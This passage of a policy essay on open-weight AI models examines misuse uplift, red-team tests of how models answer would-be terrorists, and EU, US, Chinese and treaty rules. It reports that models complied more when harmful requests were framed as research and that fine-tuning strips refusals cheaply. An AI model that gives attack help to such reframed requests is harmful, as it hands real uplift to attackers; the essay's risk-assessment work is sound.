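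Past incidents don't show how much more harm a person can do with a model, because some of the people who used one would have done the same harm without it. Researchers have mostly tried to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps compared with the tools people already have.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone who thinks an open model is dangerous should be able to answer six questions:

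1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. How much does the open model add, given that risk and those defences?
5. How hard would it be to defend against the addition?
6. What has the assessor assumed, and what is still uncertain?

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had each answered only some of these questions, and not the same ones, which they think explains much of the disagreement about open models. For example, getting a model to write a convincing scam email identifies a threat, but it doesn't by itself show that victims will lose more money, because criminals could already write such emails and spam filters already block many of them.

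Marginal risk is hard to judge even in a real case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleges that the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building an explosive device. ChatGPT made a difference only if it gave the suspect something the videos didn't, or gave it faster.

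The added harm also depends on who is using the model, because an explanation that saves a novice a month may not help a chemist at all. Zhang argues that two laboratories with different attackers in mind can appear to measure the same risk when each is measuring the change from a different baseline.

### What models tell would-be attackers

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how AI models respond to people planning attacks. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. To measure uplift, the testers ran equivalent web searches and compared the model's answer with what a competent person could find in a similar time. About a third of the answers (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave usable help beyond what the searches provided. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but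 then answered.

These safeguards were less effective when people hid a harmful purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when a request came with an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same request was presented as research.

Two of the 27 models were copies of open models with their refusals removed. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. This is a smaller change than it seems for a determined attacker, because a person willing to lie about their purpose already got an answer 42% of the time on the first attempt, and could reword the question or try another model. A model without refusals saves that effort and, when run on a private computer, removes the risk of being noticed.

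The pilot probably underestimates how readily the models help. The testers asked single questions in English text, without following up or trying to trick the model, and they covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. But nobody acted on the answers, so the pilot can't show whether they would have made an attack more likely to succeed. Its results also combine very different subjects. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on blades, buying firearms and improvised chemical weapons. A low refusal rate is much more worrying for chemical weapons than for knives, which most people can use without instructions.

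A larger follow-up in October tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model could therefore refuse almost all of the hundreds of requests and still fail. This strict standard is reasonable for weapons, but it makes the failure rate a poor guide to how much help a typical model gives.

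Every model with its refusals removed failed the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before the change and about 3 afterwards. But it's a small model from 2024 with far less knowledge than a frontier model, so the answers it no longer refuses to give may be wrong. Wrong answers could even make an attack less likely to succeed.

The testers also found more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face advertising uncensored or unprotected models. They found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

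### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only the ordinary internet, set both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. This measures usefulness more directly than grading the model's answers, because participants have to use what the model tells them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley that tested novices on biosecurity knowledge. Novices with access to several frontier models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with internet search, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Experts with internet access had taken four of the same sets of tasks, and the novices with models beat them on three.

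The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilful user could presumably get more out of them. About 90% of the participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from these closed models despite the safeguards. If a closed model will already answer a novice's questions, an open model of the same ability adds less to what a novice can do than the fourfold figure suggests.

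The results were very different when novices had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were standard procedures that together resembled part of the work of a virology laboratory. About four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with about five without them (6.6%).

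The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, though this could have been chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with models somewhat reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

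Together, the trials suggest that a lack of practical skill holds back novices in biology more than a lack of information does. That may change as models get better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment. Both trials used closed models from 2025. Today's best open models should be at least as good in general ability, so researchers could now repeat the trials with models that anyone can download.

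In cybersecurity, a published trial of an open model found little benefit, but it is badly out of date. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced hackers, attempted one hacking challenge using the internet and then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experienced hackers nor the others improved significantly. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have improved their results, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

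Llama 3 could only give advice, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete whole attacks on simulated company networks by itself. A novice would have almost no chance of doing this without the model, so the uplift could be enormous. The gain would probably be smaller on real networks, which are harder to break into.

### The preference for simple weapons

Many terrorism researchers think the danger from AI is easy to exaggerate. CSIS points out that guns and several kinds of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about technology because a failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses the group and can lead the police to its members. Even the attacks of September 11, 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks.

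A chatbot also can't supply much of what an attack requires. People without training often fail because they panic, make basic mistakes or organise the attack badly. Complicated attacks need money, experience and people who trust each other. Biological weapons need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in such weapons. CSIS therefore expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and thinks AI will matter most for propaganda, recruitment and other support work.

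This is a good argument about attacks in the near future, but it relies heavily on the choices terrorists made when complicated weapons were hard to build. Some groups may have used bombs because they preferred simple methods, while others may have wanted something worse but not known how to make it. If models remove part of that difficulty, groups that lacked the knowledge could behave differently, and we can't tell from the historical record how common such groups are.

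A private model that answers everything is a simple tool, so terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable tools is a reason to expect them to use open models. Tech Against Terrorism argues that they don't need to develop their own AI, because they can take an open model, remove its safeguards and run it offline. Their attacks won't necessarily become more sophisticated, though. A terrorist could use an advanced model to plan an ordinary bombing, which would fit the modest increase that CSIS predicts.

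Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, make a related point about al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Both groups are highly decentralised, and many attackers act in their name without belonging to either. Tools that make attacks easier to plan are especially useful to these attackers, who have nobody experienced to ask.

There is also some evidence that armed groups are adopting AI faster than the sceptics expect. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in Nigeria, has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. Boko Haram is an established insurgency with its own fighters and weapons, so this is better evidence about organised groups than about what one person can do.

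### How a small change in success adds up

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars between smaller powers could worsen the dangers of AI, divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a serious attack and 0.1% succeed, which is one successful attack a year on average. If models raise the success rate to 0.5%, there would be five successful attacks a year and five times as many victims. More than 99% of attempts fail in both cases, so a person who looked at typical attackers would conclude that the models had made no difference.

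These numbers are invented, but a fivefold increase doesn't require dramatic help at any one stage. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has a 25% chance of completing each:

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

If a model makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance per step rises to 35%:

0.35⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The figure of 1.4 is the central estimate from the laboratory trial. People with models in that trial were no more likely to finish the whole sequence, which is a reason not to take this calculation too literally. Real steps also aren't independent, since someone who is bad at the first is probably bad at the rest. And if any step is impossible, for example because the attacker can't get a necessary material, the chance of success is zero however good the advice is.

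The example also shows why uplift trials have trouble measuring how much a model would help with a real attack. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.1% to 0.5%. The laboratory trial had fewer than 80. Researchers therefore test easier tasks, at which many people succeed, and then have to guess what the results mean for a long and difficult attack.

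The number of attempts could rise too. If a model also encouraged another 1,000 people to try, and they were as capable as the first 1,000, there would be ten successful attacks a year. The additional people would probably be less capable, since those who need encouragement from a chatbot are unlikely to be the best prepared. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* rates a rise in the success rate as more likely than a rise in the number of attempts or their severity.

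### Whose abilities change most

Zhang divides each of six attacker attributes into levels. Prior knowledge, for example, runs from knowing nothing about the field to having mastered it. This attribute largely determines how much help the attacker needs from the model. An expert needs only a little, while a novice may depend on the model for tasks that an expert would find routine.

A novice's abilities probably change most in hacking, because the model can do the practical work as well as explain it. A second attribute is organisation, where the lowest level is one to four people who do everything themselves and the middle level is a group of 12 to 30 with specialised roles. Someone running several AI agents could also get some of the benefits of the larger group, at least for work done on a computer, without recruiting anyone who might talk to the police.

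In biology, the greatest worry may be people with some training. Zhang draws on earlier research on weapons programmes that distinguishes novices, experts and "sub-experts", who know the theory of their discipline well but have no practical experience of weapons. Unlike a complete novice, a sub-expert can understand a model's advice, notice when it is wrong, and may already have a laboratory to work in. A model doesn't provide access to restricted equipment, so it adds most for people who already have that access and lack only some of the knowledge.

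The added harm also depends on how likely each kind of attacker already was to succeed. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attempts come from novices with a 0.01% chance of success and ten come from skilled groups with a 9% chance. Together they would produce about one success a year, mostly from the skilled groups. Making the novices ten times as likely to succeed would add about 0.9 successes a year, the same as making the skilled groups twice as likely to succeed. A trial that recruited only novices would not measure the effect on skilled groups.

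Developers don't agree on which of these people to prepare for. Zhang reviewed 12 companies' published safety policies and found that some described the attacker carefully. The start-up Magic, for instance, considers a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others use terms like "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of this kind, even though they can't tighten a model's safeguards after release if they guessed wrong.

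### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, works backward from a first major attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could lead to it. It ends with nine predictions about an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack, each specific enough for events to prove it wrong.

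In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview by Pazzanese (2026), researcher Stephen Casper explains that a terrorist incident counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. Casper expects such an incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

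That second prediction is probably right, but it isn't very bold, since it would fail only if the attackers used a well-protected closed model or a model no longer at the frontier. Knowing how likely each of Casper's two possibilities is would be more useful for deciding what to do about open weights. The developer of a poorly protected closed model can fix its protections after the first attack, but an open model remains available for further attacks.

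The thresholds also affect which kind of disaster comes first. If a model helps most with hacking, an individual might cause a billion dollars of damage before anyone kills 50 people with AI-assisted biology. But most people who cause that much damage by hacking will probably be after money, and extortion gangs aren't usually terrorist groups. The first disaster made possible by an open model may therefore not count as an AI-enabled terrorist attack.

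### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much more extreme possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it has no way to undo an invention.

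Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. In reality, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial facilities, which few governments and no individuals have managed to put together. Very few people want to destroy a city, but if one person in a million did, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world. Even if 99.9% of them failed each year, the rest would destroy about eight cities a year.

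Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He claims only that the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously, not that it is true.

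The argument depends on several assumptions. Some technology has to give individuals enormous destructive power without requiring anything scarce. A few people have to want to use it, which seems safe to assume. The police must be unable to catch nearly all of these people beforehand, and governments must be unable to cooperate well enough to keep the technology away from them. Defences must also fail to keep up. If a cheap vaccine or a software update can stop an attack, the technology behind it isn't a black ball.

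No open model released so far fits this description. Models can supply expertise, but people still have to obtain the materials. Hacking comes closest to needing only a computer, though even a very damaging cyberattack would usually leave people alive to repair the systems. A pandemic could cause devastation on the scale Bostrom has in mind, but the trials suggest that advice alone is still far from enough for a novice to start one. The worrying case would be a model that, perhaps together with cheap automated laboratories, removed the need for practical skill in biology as completely as Kimi K3.1 Pro removes the need for hacking skill on AISI's simulated networks.

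Bostrom considers two measures for getting out of a vulnerable world. One is policing that could stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. The other is a global authority strong enough to make every country take part. Some people find these measures almost as alarming as the problem, and Bostrom acknowledges that a government with such powers could abuse them. Less drastic policing would depend on noticing suspicious preparations, but if someone runs a model on a disconnected home computer, the police have nothing to notice until that person buys materials or approaches a target.

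## Which laws apply to released weights, and whom do they bind?

As of December 2026, most rules on open-weight models apply to the companies that release them, and hardly any to the people who download them. The European Union puts binding duties on developers. The United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements, which reportedly exclude open models. China has drafted export controls that would allow most open releases. None of these rules stops someone from downloading a model, removing its refusals and running it at home. Criminal law covers what that person does with the model, but the police usually learn of it only after the harm is done, unless they come across the preparations.

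### The EU's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies in any country that make a general-purpose AI model available in the EU, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough test for which models are general-purpose. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

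All developers of such models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Normally they must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are outside it. The developer of an open model is exempt from the last three duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and if its licence lets everyone use, change and share the model without paying. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data from downloaders for anything other than security.

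The paperwork this exemption waives would do little to prevent misuse. The duties that could help apply to models with "systemic risk", and open models are not exempt from them. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models.

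The leading open models probably cross the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Moonshot would have reached it after about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A model small enough for a gaming computer, with 30 billion weights, would need to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the same total. The models that are easiest to run privately are therefore the least likely to fall under the strictest duties, unless the Commission designates them.

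De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that the act's safeguards suit closed models and become much less effective once weights are public. Protecting weights against theft, for instance, makes little sense once anyone can download them. The argument holds for safeguards that apply after release, but testing and risk assessment happen before it. If the tests show that a model is dangerous and no safeguard would survive publication, a developer that took its duty to reduce the risk seriously would have to keep the weights closed. It isn't clear that the Commission would require this.

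Developers outside the EU may also be able to avoid these duties. A developer normally remains responsible for a model it supplies to a company outside the EU if that company builds it into a product for the European market. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the responsibility passes to that company, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Excluding EU use in a licence might satisfy a regulator, but it wouldn't prevent people in the EU from downloading the model.

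### Fines, recalls and amendments

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes a change from an earlier, "very cooperative" approach.

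In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which run on closed models that OpenAI can switch off. The Commission could make the developer of an open model stop offering it in Europe, but a recall order wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

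Fines work only if the developer has something to lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there and has good reason to cooperate, while a small foreign laboratory with no European customers might ignore the Commission's letter. The Commission would then have trouble collecting a fine.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those rules cover particular applications of AI, so the delay doesn't change the duties of general-purpose model developers.

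The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban takes effect. The ban could be useful against apps that undress people in photos, because those apps need customers and a way to take payment. It adds less against offenders on dark web forums, who were already committing serious crimes and hiding from the police.

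### When does someone who alters a model become responsible for it?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. In that case the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other models.

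Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a person could do it more than 16,000 times before reaching the higher limit. Reaching that limit would cost about $3.5 million at the lowest H100 rental price. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less computing than one such fine-tuning run.

The Commission set the computing-power limit high so that a hospital or start-up adapting a model doesn't have to document the whole thing, which is reasonable. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone who uses a short fine-tuning run to remove all of a model's refusals has no duties as a developer, even if they upload the result for everyone to use. The original developer isn't responsible for the change either, so under these rules nobody has to assess the altered model.

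### The voluntary framework in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the government to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

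The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models", a phrase that covers open weights as well as closed services.

In August the White House settled how the voluntary tests would work and apparently left out open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three anonymous people familiar with the policy. The exemption is well reported, but outsiders can't check its wording because the White House kept the framework secret. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as something outsiders didn't know.

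The exemption has practical reasons behind it. The framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which the US government can hardly expect from Chinese companies. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". American open models were also well behind the best closed models in August, so the government may have thought testing them first was a poor use of its time.

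Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues the opposite. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but says this is no reason to excuse their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. This seems the stronger argument, at least for American developers. The government can only usefully test an open model before publication, so the exemption leaves out the models for which early testing is most valuable. Foreign developers also sometimes cooperate. British and American testers, for example, examined Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights.

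The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If so, the exemption would matter even more, because a company with a powerful model could avoid an unofficial licence by publishing the weights.

The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Several of these companies have published open models, so their auditors could examine how they make release decisions. But the six don't include Moonshot, DeepSeek,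 Z.AI or Alibaba, which make the leading open models, or Amazon, which released Ergo that week.

Some American officials would prefer to target Chinese models directly. Lawfare has reported talk of making companies liable for hosting the models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

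### California and New York

Two states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. It makes no exception for open weights. Developers must publish a report when they release a covered model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

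New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days.

Both thresholds are ten times the EU's. A model of Kimi K3's size would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, so even the largest Chinese open models may fall below it. California's law mainly requires disclosure, so a developer that honestly describes a dangerous model and then publishes its weights could fully comply. A company might still hold a model back to avoid embarrassment over its reports, particularly if it sells to American businesses.

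### What export law can and can't do

Export controls seem the obvious way to keep a technology from foreigners. Cremean (2026) defines US export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can also count as an export.

But these regulations generally don't cover technology or software already available to the public without restrictions. Otherwise a professor would need a licence to discuss a published paper with a foreign student. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that when the Biden administration put certain closed model weights under export control in January 2025, it left out published ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule, so even the control on closed weights never had much effect.

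The US government could change how it treats published weights. There is a precedent in a 2020 rule that kept controls on computer files a machine can use directly to make certain firearm parts, even when someone posts them online. A similar rule for AI could stop an American company from publishing a model without a licence, although the company might well challenge it in court as a restriction on free speech. The rule would not affect copies already on computers in dozens of countries.

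On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government was treating access to these closed models as an export, even though the weights stayed with Anthropic.

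The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic", and it cut off many people who had done nothing wrong, including Americans. But a single letter to Anthropic immediately stopped all use of the models, because every request went through the company's service.

No equivalent letter exists for published weights, because nobody could comply with it. If the Commerce Department had written to Moonshot in December about Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could have closed its own app and taken down its download page, but everyone who already had the file could have kept using it. In June the US government considered Mythos 5 too sensitive for any foreigner to use without a licence. Once Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, anyone in the world could download a model that performed comparably to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests of attacks on simulated networks.

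Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Controls on the weights themselves are less promising. Just Security points out that they would do little about domestic misuse and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

### China's draft export controls

China's rules may matter more than America's, because most of the leading open models come from China. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software flaws.

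The commerce ministry gave a reason that would fit in most Western reports on the subject. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of such technology, it said, they could endanger both national security and the common security of mankind. (The ministry's answers are in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).)

The same draft is lenient towards open models. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could export it almost as soon as they reported it. The controls would not cover anything already public through open-source release or academic papers, or access through an app, a website or an API.

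For preventing misuse, this is nearly the reverse of what one might want. The draft treats a service that runs on the developer's machines about as leniently as open weights, even though the developer can monitor and shut off the service but not the weights. It is stricter with a company that installs a restricted model for a customer abroad. That makes sense if the main aim is to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals, but less sense if the aim is to keep it from criminals, who can use the published version.

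The strictness of the rules depends on which models count as prohibited technology. A company can get an automatic licence for restricted technology but not for prohibited technology. A general-purpose model that writes good code can also write malicious code, but it isn't obviously a "technology for generating malicious code". In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an industry researcher says the draft prohibits the export of "core large models" and restricts "important" ones. The article's examples of prohibited models are much narrower, such as models trained on sensitive national data. If the ministries keep to the narrow reading, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably get its licence automatically.

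The draft's new controls wouldn't cover the weights of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, because Z.AI published them in late August, before the draft appeared. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Open models had therefore nearly caught up with the April frontier at writing exploits too, the skill on which Kimi K3 had done so badly in July.

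One part of the policy took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting the listed technologies, pending final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases within a week, according to a state media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The burden seems light so far, but the government now learns in advance which models are about to be released. AsiaOne also mentions a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such limits would affect open weights far more than the draft does.

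### One download, from developer to user

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 30 billion weights, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and uploads it to an American model-sharing site under a permissive licence. Jonas, who lives in Belgium, downloads it. He rents two chips from an American cloud company for a day, trains away the model's refusals and copies the result to his gaming computer. He plans to hack dental practices and threaten to publish their patients' records unless they pay him.

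The developer has made the model available in the EU, so it owes the Commission a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It is exempt from the other paperwork, and its model is below the threshold for systemic risk. California's and New York's laws don't cover a model of this size. In China, the developer may have had to register before uploading the model, if the model contains any of the listed technologies. The developer could have met all these duties without knowing about Jonas.

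The sharing site isn't the model's provider under the AI Act, because it neither developed the model nor offers it under its own name. EU law on online platforms requires the site to act on illegal content once someone reports it, but an ordinary language model isn't illegal content. The site would face more legal risk if Jonas uploaded a model built to make child abuse images.

Jonas paid the cloud company for a day's use of two chips. None of the AI rules described here requires the company to find out what he was training, though several governments and researchers have proposed such duties. The company must hand over its records if a court orders it to, but someone would first have to suspect Jonas.

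Jonas has used far too little computing to become a provider. He would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what was used to train the original model, and two H100s running for a day perform roughly 7 × 10¹⁹. The AI Act also puts duties on people who use AI systems, but it exempts personal, non-professional use, which may or may not cover extortion. If he had chosen Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, its developer would probably have had to assess the model's risks before release, but Jonas's duties would have been the same.

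Criminal law is the first body of law aimed directly at the attacker. Breaking into the dentists' computers is a crime in Belgium, and so is the extortion, whether he used an open model, a closed one or none. If he attacked American practices, he could face charges in the US too. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

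The police can sometimes act before an attack. An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to punish people who make or obtain programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if they intend them to be used that way. A prosecutor could argue that Jonas's altered model is such a program. His lawyer would reply that a model without refusals can also write poetry and fix spreadsheets, and that many people remove refusals out of curiosity or irritation. The prosecutor would need other evidence that Jonas planned an attack, such as a list of targets or messages to an accomplice. If Jonas works alone and keeps everything on a disconnected computer, the police may have no reason to look for that evidence until the first dentist reports an attack.

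## Why would a treaty between governments leave a gap?

A treaty could stop most developers from publishing dangerous new models, but it couldn't take back models people have already downloaded. Some states would also refuse to join, and some would join and cheat. Even a state that joins in good faith has to pass its own laws and enforce them, because a treaty doesn't bind private individuals directly. Governments had some success with outsiders, cheats and private criminals when they tried to control nuclear and chemical weapons, but they have no experience of recalling a file from private computers.

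### States that stay out and states that cheat

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, which is almost every country. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, and United Nations sanctions haven't persuaded it to stop. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a good record for a treaty about bombs, because a country that builds one doesn't normally hand out copies. (Pakistan came closest, when one of its leading scientists sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.)

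Four exceptions would ruin a treaty on open weights, because a model published in one country is available in all of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They think their draft treaty has to be stricter than the nuclear treaty because a single failure could be fatal.

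Cheating can be hard to detect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The convention has no inspections, so the other members had no formal way to check.

Breaking a treaty on open weights would be harder to hide in one respect, because publishing a model is a public act. But a government could let a company train a forbidden model in secret, and the weights could then appear on a file-sharing site under a false name. The government would deny responsibility, and it might be telling the truth, since a thief or an angry employee could have posted them.

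### One release is enough

Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If several well-meaning people each judge whether an action is wise, and any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

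A treaty with gaps would still help. Suppose eight of the ten developers are in countries that join, and their chance of publishing falls from 10% to 1%, while the other two carry on as before:

1 − (0.99⁸ × 0.9²) ≈ 25%

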